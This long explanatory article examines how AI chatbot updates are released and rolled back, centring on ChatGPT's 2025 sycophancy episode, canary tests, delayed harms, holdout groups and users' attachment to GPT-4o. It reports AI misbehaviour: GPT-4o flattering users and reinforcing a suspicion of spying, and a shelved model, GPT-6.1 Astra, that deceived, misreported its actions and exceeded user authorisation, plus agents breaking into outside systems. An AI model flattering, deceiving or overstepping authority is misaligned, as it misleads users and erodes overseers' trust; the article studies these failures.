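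There are several possible reasons why the test group liked a version that the public mocked. Someone who hears that their idea is brilliant has nothing to compare the praise with, but once everybody had the update, people posted their conversations and could see that it praised everything. Users may also enjoy flattery at first and tire of it later, which would fit OpenAI's admission that it had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Average approval may even have stayed high throughout that weekend, with the complaints coming from a vocal minority. Neither post gives figures that would rule this out.

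Willison published the system prompts from before and after the change, which a user had extracted from the model. The old prompt included an instruction to match the user's vibe, which the new one replaced with instructions to be warm but honest and to avoid flattery. OpenAI later confirmed that the old phrase had not caused the fault and that the new prompt was a temporary fix during the rollback.

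The prompt change took effect within hours because engineers only had to replace a short text, while the servers went on running the same model. To replace the weights, each server has to load a very large file into the memory of its chips, and the other servers have to handle its requests while it does so. If engineers can spare a tenth of the servers at a time, they need ten rounds, which take about a day at a little over two hours each, with checks in between. OpenAI gives only a general reason for how long the rollback took, saying it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. The update had also taken about a day to go out.

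Changing the system prompt was the quicker remedy, but it was also weaker. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) notes that system prompts are easy to change but affect a model's output less than changes in post-training do. An instruction can restrain a trained tendency without removing it, so OpenAI needed both steps.

### Measured against release practice

Much of OpenAI's response followed good release engineering practice. It returned to a previous version that it had ready instead of trying to retrain the faulty one under pressure, and it used a quick partial fix to limit the damage during the slower rollback. Its public account also reminded Willison of a good outage report, though the fault here was in an AI's personality.

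The release broke several rules. The update bundled many changes, so rolling it back meant giving up the improvements in memory and in science and maths problem-solving along with the ratings signal.

OpenAI also went from a small test to all users in about a day, and monitored the model closely afterwards instead of between steps. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so a two-day pause at 5% would have exposed roughly 25 million people. That is still a lot, and probably enough for users to have made the same jokes about cereal.

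A pause would not have helped if the company had looked only at the same approval metrics. It needed a metric that counts sycophancy as a failure. For example, testers could ask a model about the same business plan twice, presenting it once as the user's own and once as a rival's. A candid model gives roughly the same verdict both times, so the gap measures the flattery. This resembles Google's practice of sending a service inputs with known answers, except that testers know only that the two answers should agree.

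Users also received little warning. OpenAI says it did not proactively announce the update because it expected the change to be subtle. Altman posted about it on X, and an April 25 entry in the release notes mentioned "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations. The entry did not disclose that user ratings now shaped the training. Such notices matter more for a model than for a price service, because a company with no metric for a fault depends on users' reports, and those reports are more useful if users know what changed and when.

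### What OpenAI promised

In its two posts OpenAI announced changes to its process. The main ones were:

- to approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each launch, and to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block it, even when A/B tests look good
- to let volunteers try some new versions before launch, in what it called an "alpha" phase
- to give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision
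- to improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and to add sycophancy evaluations to the launch process
- to measure better how closely its models follow the Model Spec
- to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations

It also promised users more control, including a choice of default personalities, which it has since introduced.

When GPT-5 launched in August 2025, OpenAI reported sycophancy scores based on fixed messages that resemble real traffic. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast version 0.052 and its reasoning version 0.040, where lower is better. OpenAI also measured sycophancy in early A/B tests, so its live testing now included a metric that could count against a model people liked. Those tests found 69% less sycophancy than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less among paid users.

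OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, which weakens the evidence somewhat. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the launch, accepts that subtle flattery is a large improvement on the obnoxious kind, but warns that a model trained against one form of flattery may learn to flatter people without their noticing. If the training and testing scores miss the same subtle flattery, both can improve while it remains. OpenAI does not say how much the two scores differ.

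Two months later the company added evaluations on emotional reliance and other subjects. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that the October 3 version of the default model gave 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the desired behaviour than the August 15 version. More than 170 mental health experts took part in the work.

### Behaviour as a reason to block a launch

The best evidence that a model's behaviour can now stop its launch is GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026 but confirmed on September 28 that it had shelved the model. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests, did not always accurately disclose what it had done, and tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's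 head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar".

According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model handled complex tasks better and was less likely to stop before finishing a task. This time, unlike in April 2025, doubts about behaviour outweighed good results on some measures.

This only partly tests the promise, because OpenAI had measurements to rely on. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. The harder part of the promise was to block a launch when experts feel uneasy even though every number looks good. OpenAI was also under unusual pressure that month, after its agents had broken into outside systems and it had halted some of its training. An agent that exceeds its authority can do kinds of damage that a flattering chatbot cannot.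 The release notes up to August 2026 mention no launch that OpenAI blocked because of a model's personality, although companies rarely announce launches they block.

Other launches went ahead with known faults. OpenAI launched GPT-5's fast version even though it did significantly worse than GPT-4o on two categories of prohibited content, and promised improvements. The October 2026 update of GPT-6 Luna made more factual errors than the version it replaced, although hallucination is on the list of blocking concerns. A blocking concern evidently can stop a launch only if it is severe enough, and OpenAI has not said how severe that is.

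A later rollback shows that a failure metric can reveal a problem without a public outcry, because software can count flagged content automatically. On June 6, 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, that it had deployed less than a week earlier to improve the length of responses. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, its automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags.

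### Announcements and the pull of usage

OpenAI has been inconsistent in disclosing the drawbacks of its updates. In June 2025 it listed known limitations when it launched an upgrade to voice conversations and the model o3-pro. When it announced changes to the tone of its default models in February, March and May 2026, it described only the benefits. OpenAI research lead Michelle Pokras wrote on social media that the May update also improved sycophancy and factuality, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality*, but the release note covers only style and quality. OpenAI published the Luna update with its unfavourable scores, which is much closer to what the company had promised.

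A less visible change in January 2026 resembles Anthropic's mistake with the effort setting. On January 10, OpenAI reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking reasoned at its two lower settings because it had observed that users prefer faster responses. It also accidentally reduced reasoning time at the Extended setting, which people choose when they want more reasoning. The release notes list the change only under February 4, when OpenAI fixed the error. Users notice speed at once but may not notice a slightly worse answer, so their preference is a weak guide to answer quality here too.

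In March OpenAI removed teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…" from a model it had released 13 days earlier. Such phrases invite another message, so they would raise a metric that counts continued use. OpenAI does not say where they came from.

Outsiders cannot see whether expert testers now carry more weight, but they can see a strong incentive in the other direction. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange", according to four employees who spoke to the Times. He wrote that the new, safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo with the goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. That goal gives whoever reads an A/B test a reason to favour the version people come back to, though it is not a launch rule.

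### Caught within days

The process arguably worked. OpenAI reversed a bad update within five days of starting the rollout, whereas Anthropic needed about six weeks to fix the faults in Claude Code. No set of tests covers everything, and OpenAI argues that real-world use helps it find subtle problems with tone. If a company can roll back quickly, a short period with a flattering chatbot may be acceptable.

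This is a fair defence of how OpenAI handled HH, but HH was unusually easy to catch because its flattery was absurd. A milder version would have caused little outcry, and the approval metrics would have remained favourable.

OpenAI already had such a version. The model it restored, known internally as GG, had been the default since late March and was one of the "last couple of" updates Altman had mentioned. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in maths, science and coding. In March, before HH came out, Altman and other leaders had also received puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

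GG was presumably also the control in the A/B test, since it was the version people were using. If so, even a sycophancy metric would have measured only how much more HH flattered users than GG, which already flattered them too much. Google's advice to check absolute targets as well as the difference between the groups applies here, because a faulty release can look normal when the control is also faulty.

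OpenAI also adjusted the system prompt of the model that stayed in service, which probably helped. GPT-5, which OpenAI had trained to be less sycophantic, replaced that model on August 7, 100 days after the rollback finished. By then, some of the people who had confided in GPT-4o during those months had suffered lasting harm. OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back for users who missed it.

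## Harms that appear after the canary has ended

Users noticed the flattery in GPT-4o within days because it was visible in the answers, but many bad answers look fine at first. Label delay is the time between an output and the moment anyone can tell whether it was good. Failures can be counted during a canary only if their labels arrive before it ends.

Builders of predictive models have long had to deal with outcomes that are known only later. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) gives the examples of fraud, which a bank confirms only when a dispute ends, and loan defaults, which come months after the decision to lend. With language models, the delay depends on the type of harm.

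Some failures are visible within seconds, such as an answer in the wrong language, JSON that does not parse, or a refusal of a harmless request. An ordinary canary with enough traffic can catch these.

Other failures appear when somebody uses the model's output. A program passes its tests and then crashes on February 29. A tenant relies on wrong advice about a notice period and learns of the error from the landlord's lawyer. An agent breaks into another company's server, and that company finds out weeks later. For ordinary software, *Detecting Concept Drift for the reliability prediction of Software Defects* (2023) cites research in which people discovered defects between one day and more than 11 years after the change that caused them, with medians typically around 90 days or less.

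The slowest harms build up over months, and often no single answer causes them. A lonely man talks to the assistant every evening and stops calling his friends. A programmer lets it do all the debugging and forgets how to do it himself. The assistant tells a woman every night that she may be right to suspect her neighbours of spying on her, and she becomes certain. All three use the product more, so usage figures can make the harm look like success. Some labels for these harms never arrive, which researchers call extreme latency, according to *Stream-based Active Learning with Verification Latency in Non-stationary Environments* (2022).

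### What three days can show

Suppose the harms from a faulty model appear 30 days after exposure on average, and the delay follows an exponential distribution. A harm that has not yet appeared then has the same chance of appearing on any given day, about 3.3%. By t days after exposure, a share of 1 − e^(−t/30) of the harms has appeared.

The canary lasts three days with steady traffic, so its answers are between zero and three days old when it ends. Averaging over those ages gives:

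share visible at the end = 1 − (30/3) × (1 − e^(−3/30)) ≈ 4.8%

Suppose a canary receives 5% of traffic, and the company then releases the model to everyone. If the canary caused 200 harms, the team sees about 10 of them.

| Days since the canary ended | Canary harms visible, out of 200 | Harms caused by the full release so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 7 | 49 | 9,300 |
| 30 | 130 | 40,000 |
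| 90 | 191 | 120,000 |

By day 7, about 1,000 harms from the full release would be visible too, so the company might well notice the fault then. But it would no longer have a control group and could only compare this month with last month. If it rolls back on day 30, about 63% of the harms from the full release will not have appeared yet. Reports will keep arriving for weeks, so someone may conclude that the rollback did not work.

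The delay also makes small differences harder to detect. Detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1.0% to 1.2% requires 43,500 responses per group if all failures are visible during the canary, but about 910,000 if only 4.8% of them are.

The exponential distribution is an optimistic assumption for a canary, because it lets some harms appear on the first day. If no harm can appear in the first ten days, a three-day canary detects nothing. With a median delay of 90 days, as for some software defects, the same formula implies that about 1% of harms appear during the canary.

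### Trials that last for weeks

Controlled trials of slow harm are still few and short. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) came closest to comparing versions of one model. The researchers used a steering vector to turn Llama 3.1 70B into five variants, from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to these variants for short conversations every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later.

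In the first session, people rated the warm variants 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, because people tired of the warm variants and came to like the cold ones more. Attachment did not fade in the same way. Users of the warm variants reported more sadness when conversations ended, by about 6 points over the month, and more interest in AI companionship in the future, but their emotional and social health was no better.

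A three-day canary would have covered three sessions, when the warm variants were near their most appealing, and ended before the first weekly question about attachment. A provider also couldn't detect the harm by giving people the new version for three days, withdrawing it and checking on them later. A single conversation had no detectable effect on interest in companionship a month later, so people would have to keep using the new version for the harm to appear.

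The trial is good evidence that a change of manner can cause these effects, because it assigned participants to variants at random. It doesn't show how large the effect of a real update would be, because it mainly compares warm and cold variants, which probably differ more than two successive releases do. Much of the rise in sadness also came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access.

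*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a joint MIT and OpenAI study in which 981 people talked to GPT-4o in ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. Those who talked longer ended up lonelier, spent less time with other people and depended more on the chatbot, even after accounting for their starting levels on these measures. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI had never before studied its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

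The trial randomly assigned whether participants typed or spoke and what they talked about, but they chose how long to talk, and lonely people may simply talk more. It had no group without a chatbot. Everyone used GPT-4o, so the trial can't show whether another version would have done better or worse.

Not every trial finds harm. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a three-week trial of Replika, a companion app, with a control group that did not use AI. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the 183 participants chatted or played word games every day, and the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. Four weeks after the trial, the word games proved more habit-forming than the chatbot. A trial of this size could easily have missed a small effect.

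Flattery may also change how people feel about each other. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), participants discussed personal problems with a flattering or a neutral AI every other day for three weeks, and the study found the effect described in its title. This matters for releases because an update can make a model more or less sycophantic, and the effect took weeks of surveys to measure.

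### What OpenAI's published rates measure

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.07% of ChatGPT's active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The newsletter Platformer applied these rates to more than 800 million weekly users and calculated 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the others.

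These are rates of distress among users, and they don't show that ChatGPT caused any of it. With so many users, many would be in distress anyway, and OpenAI published no comparison with similar people who don't use the product. OpenAI also warns that small differences in how it measures such rare events can change the figures a lot.

The rates could still serve as a canary metric if OpenAI calculated them for each version. By Lehr's rule, detecting a rise from 0.07% to 0.08% takes about 1.2 million users per group, or 0.15% of ChatGPT's users, assuming the detector makes no mistakes. OpenAI has enough users, but keeping them on one version for long enough is harder. A company with 20,000 users could not run this test.

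OpenAI compares the answers that different model versions give, not what happens to users afterward. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, the October 2025 version of GPT-5 gave the desired kind of answer 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the previous version. On emotional reliance, the scores were 97% and 50%. The company chose these conversations because models tend to fail on them, so they don't reflect ordinary use. Clinicians who judged such answers agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

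The weak earlier version of GPT-5 was itself an improvement on GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, it reduced poor responses in mental health emergencies by more than 25%, so it would have passed a canary against GPT-4o on this measure.

Kirk and colleagues mention lawsuits that followed the deaths of young users, and OpenAI says a court has coordinated a number of mental health cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding in California. These are claims, and coordinating the cases does not decide whether the claims are true. Lawsuits can bring out months of dated conversations. These may show what a particular version told one person, but they cannot show how that person would have fared with another version.

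### Leaving some users on the old version

A holdout group is a small random share of users whom the company keeps on the old version for months after everyone else has moved to the new one. This gives late harms time to appear while the company can still compare users of the two versions.

Online platforms have the most experience with long comparisons. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, who largely agreed that a long experiment rarely reverses the result of a short one. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months. If the same were true of chatbots, holdouts would seldom be worth the trouble.

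The exceptions include changes to content quality, which are uncomfortably close to sycophancy. Facebook removed some quality rules from its ranking for a random group of users, and the rules against clickbait and pages stuffed with adverts mattered most. These users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. When YouTube demoted trashy videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but up after three months.

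Platforms judge holdout experiments mainly by whether people keep using the product. A chatbot company would instead have to ask both groups about things like loneliness and time spent with friends, and would need a holdout large enough to allow for people who don't reply.

A holdout also requires the company to keep the old weights running, with a prompt and harness that suit them, and users kept on the old version miss every improvement. Meanwhile, the main version keeps changing. If the two groups differ after six months and five updates, the company can tell that the updates had an effect, but not which one caused it.

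Leaving some users on an old model can raise a more serious ethical problem. Suppose OpenAI had kept 0.1% of its users, about 800,000 people, on the August 2025 version of GPT-5 when it released the October version. At the rate OpenAI estimates, about 1,200 of them would have talked about suicidal plans in any given week. OpenAI also estimates that the new version gives inadequate answers in such conversations 65% less often, so these people would have received inadequate answers nearly three times as often as people having similar conversations with the new version.

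Medical researchers justify comparing two treatments only while they don't know which is better, and they stop when the data show which one is. That standard rules out a holdout, a group of users kept on the old model, whenever the update repairs a known danger. When nobody knows which version is worse, the held-back group may turn out to be better off. A company could send crisis conversations from both groups to the safer model, but it would then learn nothing about how the two versions handle a crisis. It could also ask for volunteers, but they may differ from other users.

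### Slower rollouts

The company could instead keep the new version at 5% for longer. In the 30-day example, the canary has to run for about 48 days before half of the harms it has caused are visible. By then it has caused about 3,200 harms, compared with 64,000 for a full release over the same period.

The drawback is that 95% of users wait seven weeks for every improvement, including safety improvements. Releases also come faster than that. For example, OpenAI replaced the first version of GPT-6 Luna after 22 days. For changing data, *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) suggests dividing the label delay by the time the change takes. At a ratio of 0.25 the label still describes current conditions, while at 2 it describes conditions that have already passed. With a 30-day delay, Luna's ratio would be about 1.4, so a typical label would arrive after the model it describes had been replaced,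 too late for a rollback but still useful for training the next version.

### Early proxies

A company that can't wait for a harm to appear can measure something earlier that predicts it. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (Huang et al., 2023) notes that firms often launch products based on short experiments, and proposes a way to estimate the effects of changes that stay in place. In tests on two WeChat experiments with more than a million users each, the method outperformed existing ones.

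The usual methods for predicting long-term outcomes from early measurements need a strong assumption, which *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) sets out. Once we know a user's early measurements, also knowing which version they had must not improve our prediction of the long-term outcome. Sycophancy can violate this assumption, because people return both to assistants that help them and to ones that flatter them.

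A proxy also becomes less reliable when a company optimizes for it. Sigerson and colleagues give the example of a platform that finds that people active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, so it starts sending everyone a notification on day 7. Day-7 activity rises but no longer predicts day-60 activity. OpenAI ran a similar risk when it used a sycophancy score as a reward in training.

Another common method estimates a predictive model's accuracy from the model's confidence. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) notes that this estimate is usually too high when conditions change, which is when people need it most.

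For chatbots, the best proxy for later harm is probably grading answers for signs of trouble, as OpenAI did with its 170 clinicians. For code, a second model can look for hidden defects before anybody runs into them. Both kinds of grading cost money and produce false alarms. Someone also has to check that bad grades predict later harm, and the workshop participants agreed that this takes at least a few long experiments.

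### Asking people later

Follow-up after full release is cheaper. The company records which model version produced each answer, so it can trace a later harm to that version. For code, the commit can include the model version. For advice, the company can write to users a month later to ask how things turned out.

*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* points out that if late labels arrive regardless of what the model did and whether it was right, the estimate of its performance is only out of date. If their arrival depends on either, the estimate is biased. Complaints have this bias, because a user whom the assistant has convinced that he is a genius is unlikely to report a fault. The company can avoid part of this bias by contacting a random sample of users.

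Follow-up reduces privacy, since the company has to keep conversations, or at least records linking people to versions, for months. It also usually lacks a control group and detects harms late. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulates an alarm that sounds when a classifier's precision (the share of its positive predictions that are right) falls by more than 5%. The alarm sounded soon after the decline began when labels were immediate, but never when they arrived a month late, though the simulation covered only a little more than a month.

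### A test on 13 data streams

*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback*, a November 2026 study, tested how much a careful release process helps when labels arrive late. It covers predictive models that get worse as the world changes, not chatbots. Its graduated policy can retrain the model, alert a person while the old model keeps working, or roll back.

The policy compares accuracy on the newest cases whose correct answers have arrived, so these comparisons always lag by the length of the label delay. Only checks that need no labels, such as time limits and tests for corrupted data, run in real time.

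Each retrained model goes through a two-stage canary. It first receives 20% of cases until 300 of them have labels, and then all cases until 600 have labels, while the old model stays ready. The policy rolls back if the new model falls behind the old one by a set margin or does worse than always guessing the most common answer, if the input data look corrupted, or if the labels don't arrive in time.

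A model that survives both stages must still show that it repairs more than it breaks. The policy looks only at cases that exactly one of the two models got right:

z = (only new right − only old right) / √(only new right + only old right)

The policy promotes the new model if z is at least 1. With 60 repairs and 45 breakages, z is about 1.5, so the new model is promoted. With 50 repairs and the same 45 breakages, z is about 0.5, so the old model stays. A full cycle takes about 6,390 cases at the default settings, including 2,400 spent waiting for labels.

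The researchers ran the graduated policy on eight real streams, including electricity, weather, flight and insect-sensor data, and on five that they made by adding faults to real ones. It fell short of their expectation that it would at least match the simpler policies everywhere and do much better in hard conditions. When one retraining counted as much as one wrong prediction, policies that retrained freely and deployed at once did best, and there was no stream on which the graduated policy beat all of its serious rivals.

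At that penalty, removing the canary raised net utility (correct predictions minus the penalties for the policy's actions) on 11 of the 13 streams and lowered it on one. It also eliminated rollbacks, because the policy rolls back only from a canary. The canary had been rejecting many retrained models that would have done better than the old one.

When one retraining was treated as equivalent to a large number of wrong predictions, the graduated policy outperformed all three alternatives on four streams: never retraining, retraining on a schedule, and retraining whenever a detector signaled a change. The table gives the number of wrong predictions treated as equivalent to one retraining.

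| Stream | Prices at which the graduated policy won |
|---|---|
| Electricity, with corrupted data and then a real change | 41 to 1,013 |
| Forest cover | 146 to 1,706 |
| Forest cover, with a gradual change added | 162 to 1,984 |
| Electricity, with an abrupt change added | 237 to 961 |

Below these ranges, the drawbacks of caution outweighed its benefits, and above them, doing nothing was better. Only one of the four streams is real and unmodified.

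The result for cheap retraining is weak evidence against canaries for chatbots. In the study's data streams, the old model keeps getting worse, so every delay in replacing it lowers accuracy, whereas a language model still answers most questions as well as it did a month ago. Producing a new version also costs any provider more than a single wrong answer does. Finally, the study counts all errors equally, so one disastrous error cannot outweigh thousands of small gains.

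The warning about rejecting good updates carries over, and so do the two clocks. A provider could use the real-time clock for crashes, refusals and broken JSON, and decide after three days. For hidden defects and emotional reliance, it would have to record the result as unknown and set a date to check again. It cannot copy the rule of rolling back when labels are late, because some harms take months to appear and it would never release anything.

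## Users' attachment to a model's manner

A company that discovers a slowly developing harm six months after a release may want to return to the earlier version. By then millions of people have got used to the newer one, and some of them like it. Rolling back changes the product they know, just as the update did for users of the earlier version.

This rarely matters with ordinary code. After engineers roll back the price service, shoppers see the same page and prices, and might notice only that the errors have stopped. An assistant consists almost entirely of its answers, so users can see any change of version, including a rollback.

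### Why the manner changes

What users call a model's personality is a set of writing habits: how warm it sounds, how long its answers are, how often it jokes, and how readily it tells people they are wrong. These habits are probabilities, so a change in one may not show in any single answer. If the old version opens 30% of its answers with praise and the new one 10%, then by Lehr's rule 64 answers from each version are enough to tell them apart, and someone who gets ten answers a day has that many within a week. To notice a rise in the failure rate from 1.0% to 1.2%, the same person would need nearly 12 years of answers from each version.

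A model's manner can change without anyone intending it, because it depends on the same weights as everything else the model does. Training a model to write better code can also make it terser. Changing its manner can in turn affect its accuracy, as when OpenAI made GPT-6 Luna briefer and less flattering and its factual errors increased.

In early 2026, ChatGPT began telling people "you're not broken" and reminding them to take a breath when they had only asked for information. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s New Update Will ‘Reduce the Cringe’ Factor* (2026) reports that some users felt infantilised and cancelled their subscriptions. A plausible guess is that the habit came from earlier training to recognise distress. OpenAI toned it down in March.

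Companies also often change a model's manner on purpose. Between January 22 and May 28, 2026, OpenAI announced six changes to the tone or style of ChatGPT's default models. On January 22 it edited the system prompt to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, and less than three weeks later it updated the model to sound more measured. In May it cut back on emoji. Axios warned in *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) that even subtle changes of tone can cause a backlash.

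### Why going back is another change

Suppose 100 of a service's 1,000 users are used to the current version and would mind a change in its manner. When the company replaces that version, 20 of them never take to the new one, and the other 80 need 30 days on average to get used to it. If the company later rolls back, it pleases the users who still miss the old version but disturbs those who have settled into the new one.

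| The company goes back after | Users who still miss the old version | Users who have settled into the new one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 92 | 8 |
| 30 days | 49 | 51 |
| 180 days | 20 | 80 |

After about a month, more users are attached to the new version's manner than to the old one's. This happens sooner if the service is growing, because new users have never known the old version and experience a rollback as an update.

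These numbers are invented, but there is some evidence that people adjust to a model's manner. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants came to like the cold variants more over four weeks. They had no earlier version to miss, so the trial doesn't show how long people take to adjust after a model is replaced. The table also includes only numbers of people, not how serious the fault is. A dangerous model may be worth withdrawing even if that disturbs most of its users.

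### Three days

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. GPT-5 replaced it on August 7, 2025, and OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch presentation. OpenAI retired eight older models at once and reopened existing conversations in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent, according to release notes quoted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025). Consumers got no notice, although developers could still use the old models through the API. OpenAI wanted GPT-5 to choose the right model for each request so that people wouldn't face a confusing menu.

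Users filled Reddit's r/ChatGPT forum with complaints. The next day Altman said that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o and that OpenAI would watch usage to decide how long to offer it. The model reappeared over the weekend behind a "show legacy models" setting, according to Thurrott's *ChatGPT's Model Picker Brings Back 4o Model Alongside New GPT-5 Controls*. Free users did not regain access, but on August 12 OpenAI returned the model to the main menu for everyone on a paid plan, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future withdrawal.

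Some of the anger came from a fault in the autoswitcher, the software that picks a model for each request. Willison also reproduces Altman's admission that it had broken on launch day and made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". OpenAI repaired it within a day. A company that judges a new model's reception in the first few days may be measuring a fault in the software around the model.

Few people had got used to GPT-5 by its first weekend, so OpenAI could have returned fully to GPT-4o without upsetting many users. The sycophancy rollback of April 2025 had the same advantage because it began three days after the update reached everyone. But a full return would have brought back GPT-4o's flattery and its poorer answers in mental health emergencies for hundreds of millions of free users. OpenAI instead offered GPT-4o as an option, which didn't affect users who preferred GPT-5.

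### Six months

If OpenAI had made GPT-4o the default again in February 2026, tens of millions of people would probably have had it as their default for the first time, because ChatGPT had grown from 700 million weekly users when GPT-5 launched to more than 800 million by October. Free users had spent six months with GPT-5 and its successors. OpenAI (2026) said in its retirement notice of January 29 that most usage had moved to GPT-5.2 and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

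That figure understates GPT-4o's popularity. Free users could not choose it, and The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* says that users largely ignored the model switcher. Willison observes that many had stayed with GPT-4o only because it was the default. The 99.9% therefore includes many people who had no strong preference. Still, a reversal would have changed the tool they used every day, and most of them would not have seen why.

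OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could use it until April 3 in Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for particular tasks. The API still offers GPT-4o, but Wu notes that on February 17 OpenAI removed the model name that gave developers the ChatGPT version. The newest dated snapshot is from November 2024, so developers can no longer request the GPT-4o that ChatGPT users knew in 2025.

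In Wu's data, protest peaked around the retirement, even though few people were still choosing the model. OpenAI had restored GPT-4o partly because some subscribers said they needed more time to move their work. Six months later, many of the remaining users did not want to move. Restoring the model had spared them an abrupt change, but it had also let them avoid getting used to a different model.

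### What users said they had lost

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) draws on 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o, collected from X between August 6 and 14, 2025. Two researchers read and coded all of them. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. Around 6% did both. One person who had named the assistant Rui wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another called the model a partner in a creative business and said losing it without notice was a huge blow.

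Lai also used keyword searches to examine why private grief turned into protest. Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7% also mentioned users' rights, compared with 14.9% of other posts, but they were not significantly more likely to express grief. About half of the 31 posts with the strongest words, such as "forced", mentioned rights. This is consistent with the idea that the way the model was withdrawn contributed to the protest. It is only an association, though, and someone who writes "forced" is already close to making a claim about rights.

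Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, gathered 150 Japanese and English posts from August 8 and 9 and found that people often described GPT-4o as a trusted partner or an AI boyfriend. Wu collected 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. Wu defined a set of categories and used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the withdrawn model, to sort the posts into them. GPT-4o mini classified 22,879 posts as giving an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o.

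| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust and a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Its style and the quality of its answers | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical values | 25% |
| Personal help and a shared history of work | 11% |

The shares are approximate, and they add up to more than 100% because a post could have two reasons. Wu has so far checked the sorting of reasons on 200 posts, and agreement between one human reader and a panel of five models was moderate to good for these six categories.

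Both hashtag studies describe campaigners, since people who were content with GPT-5 had no reason to use the tag. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts, and Wu's came from 6,270 accounts that averaged nearly ten posts each.

The general forum r/ChatGPT gives a fairer picture. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts from December 2022 to November 2025. In the week after GPT-5's launch, 1,332 of 4,898 posts were complaints about the new model, the loss of GPT-4o or missing conversations. At least 406 of those complaints, or 30%, involved emotional attachment or support, although OpenAI estimates that such uses make up less than 2% of ChatGPT's messages. According to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, the loss for other people was mainly professional, such as a broken workflow.

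The same study suggests that attachment built up over a long time. Posts about companionship began to increase soon after GPT-4o's release in May 2024, and Dai and colleagues calculate that their monitoring method would have detected growing emotional use by that October. About 6.6% of the companionship posts complained of a recent drop in quality, compared with 3.0% of all posts and 1.0% of those about using ChatGPT as a therapist. People who treat a model as a companion may notice updates sooner or mind them more.

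### Older models as a flag

A menu of older models is a feature flag that each user sets. It is the kind that reproduces an old model's manner most faithfully, because it brings back the actual weights, but it is also the most expensive. Suppose one group of chips can hold a copy of a model and serve 1,000 conversations at once. A main model with a million simultaneous conversations needs 1,000 groups. An old model with 0.1% of that traffic needs only one group to handle the load, but it needs six if the company wants to run it in three regions with a spare in each.

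Each conversation on the old model then costs six times as much, but the six groups add only 0.6% to the total. Keeping ten old models would add 6%. A small provider whose main model runs on 20 groups would have to spend 30% more to keep one old model. The cost also depends on the model's size. After the GPT-5 launch, OpenAI offered GPT-4.5 only on its most expensive consumer plan because, Altman said, "it costs a lot of GPUs".

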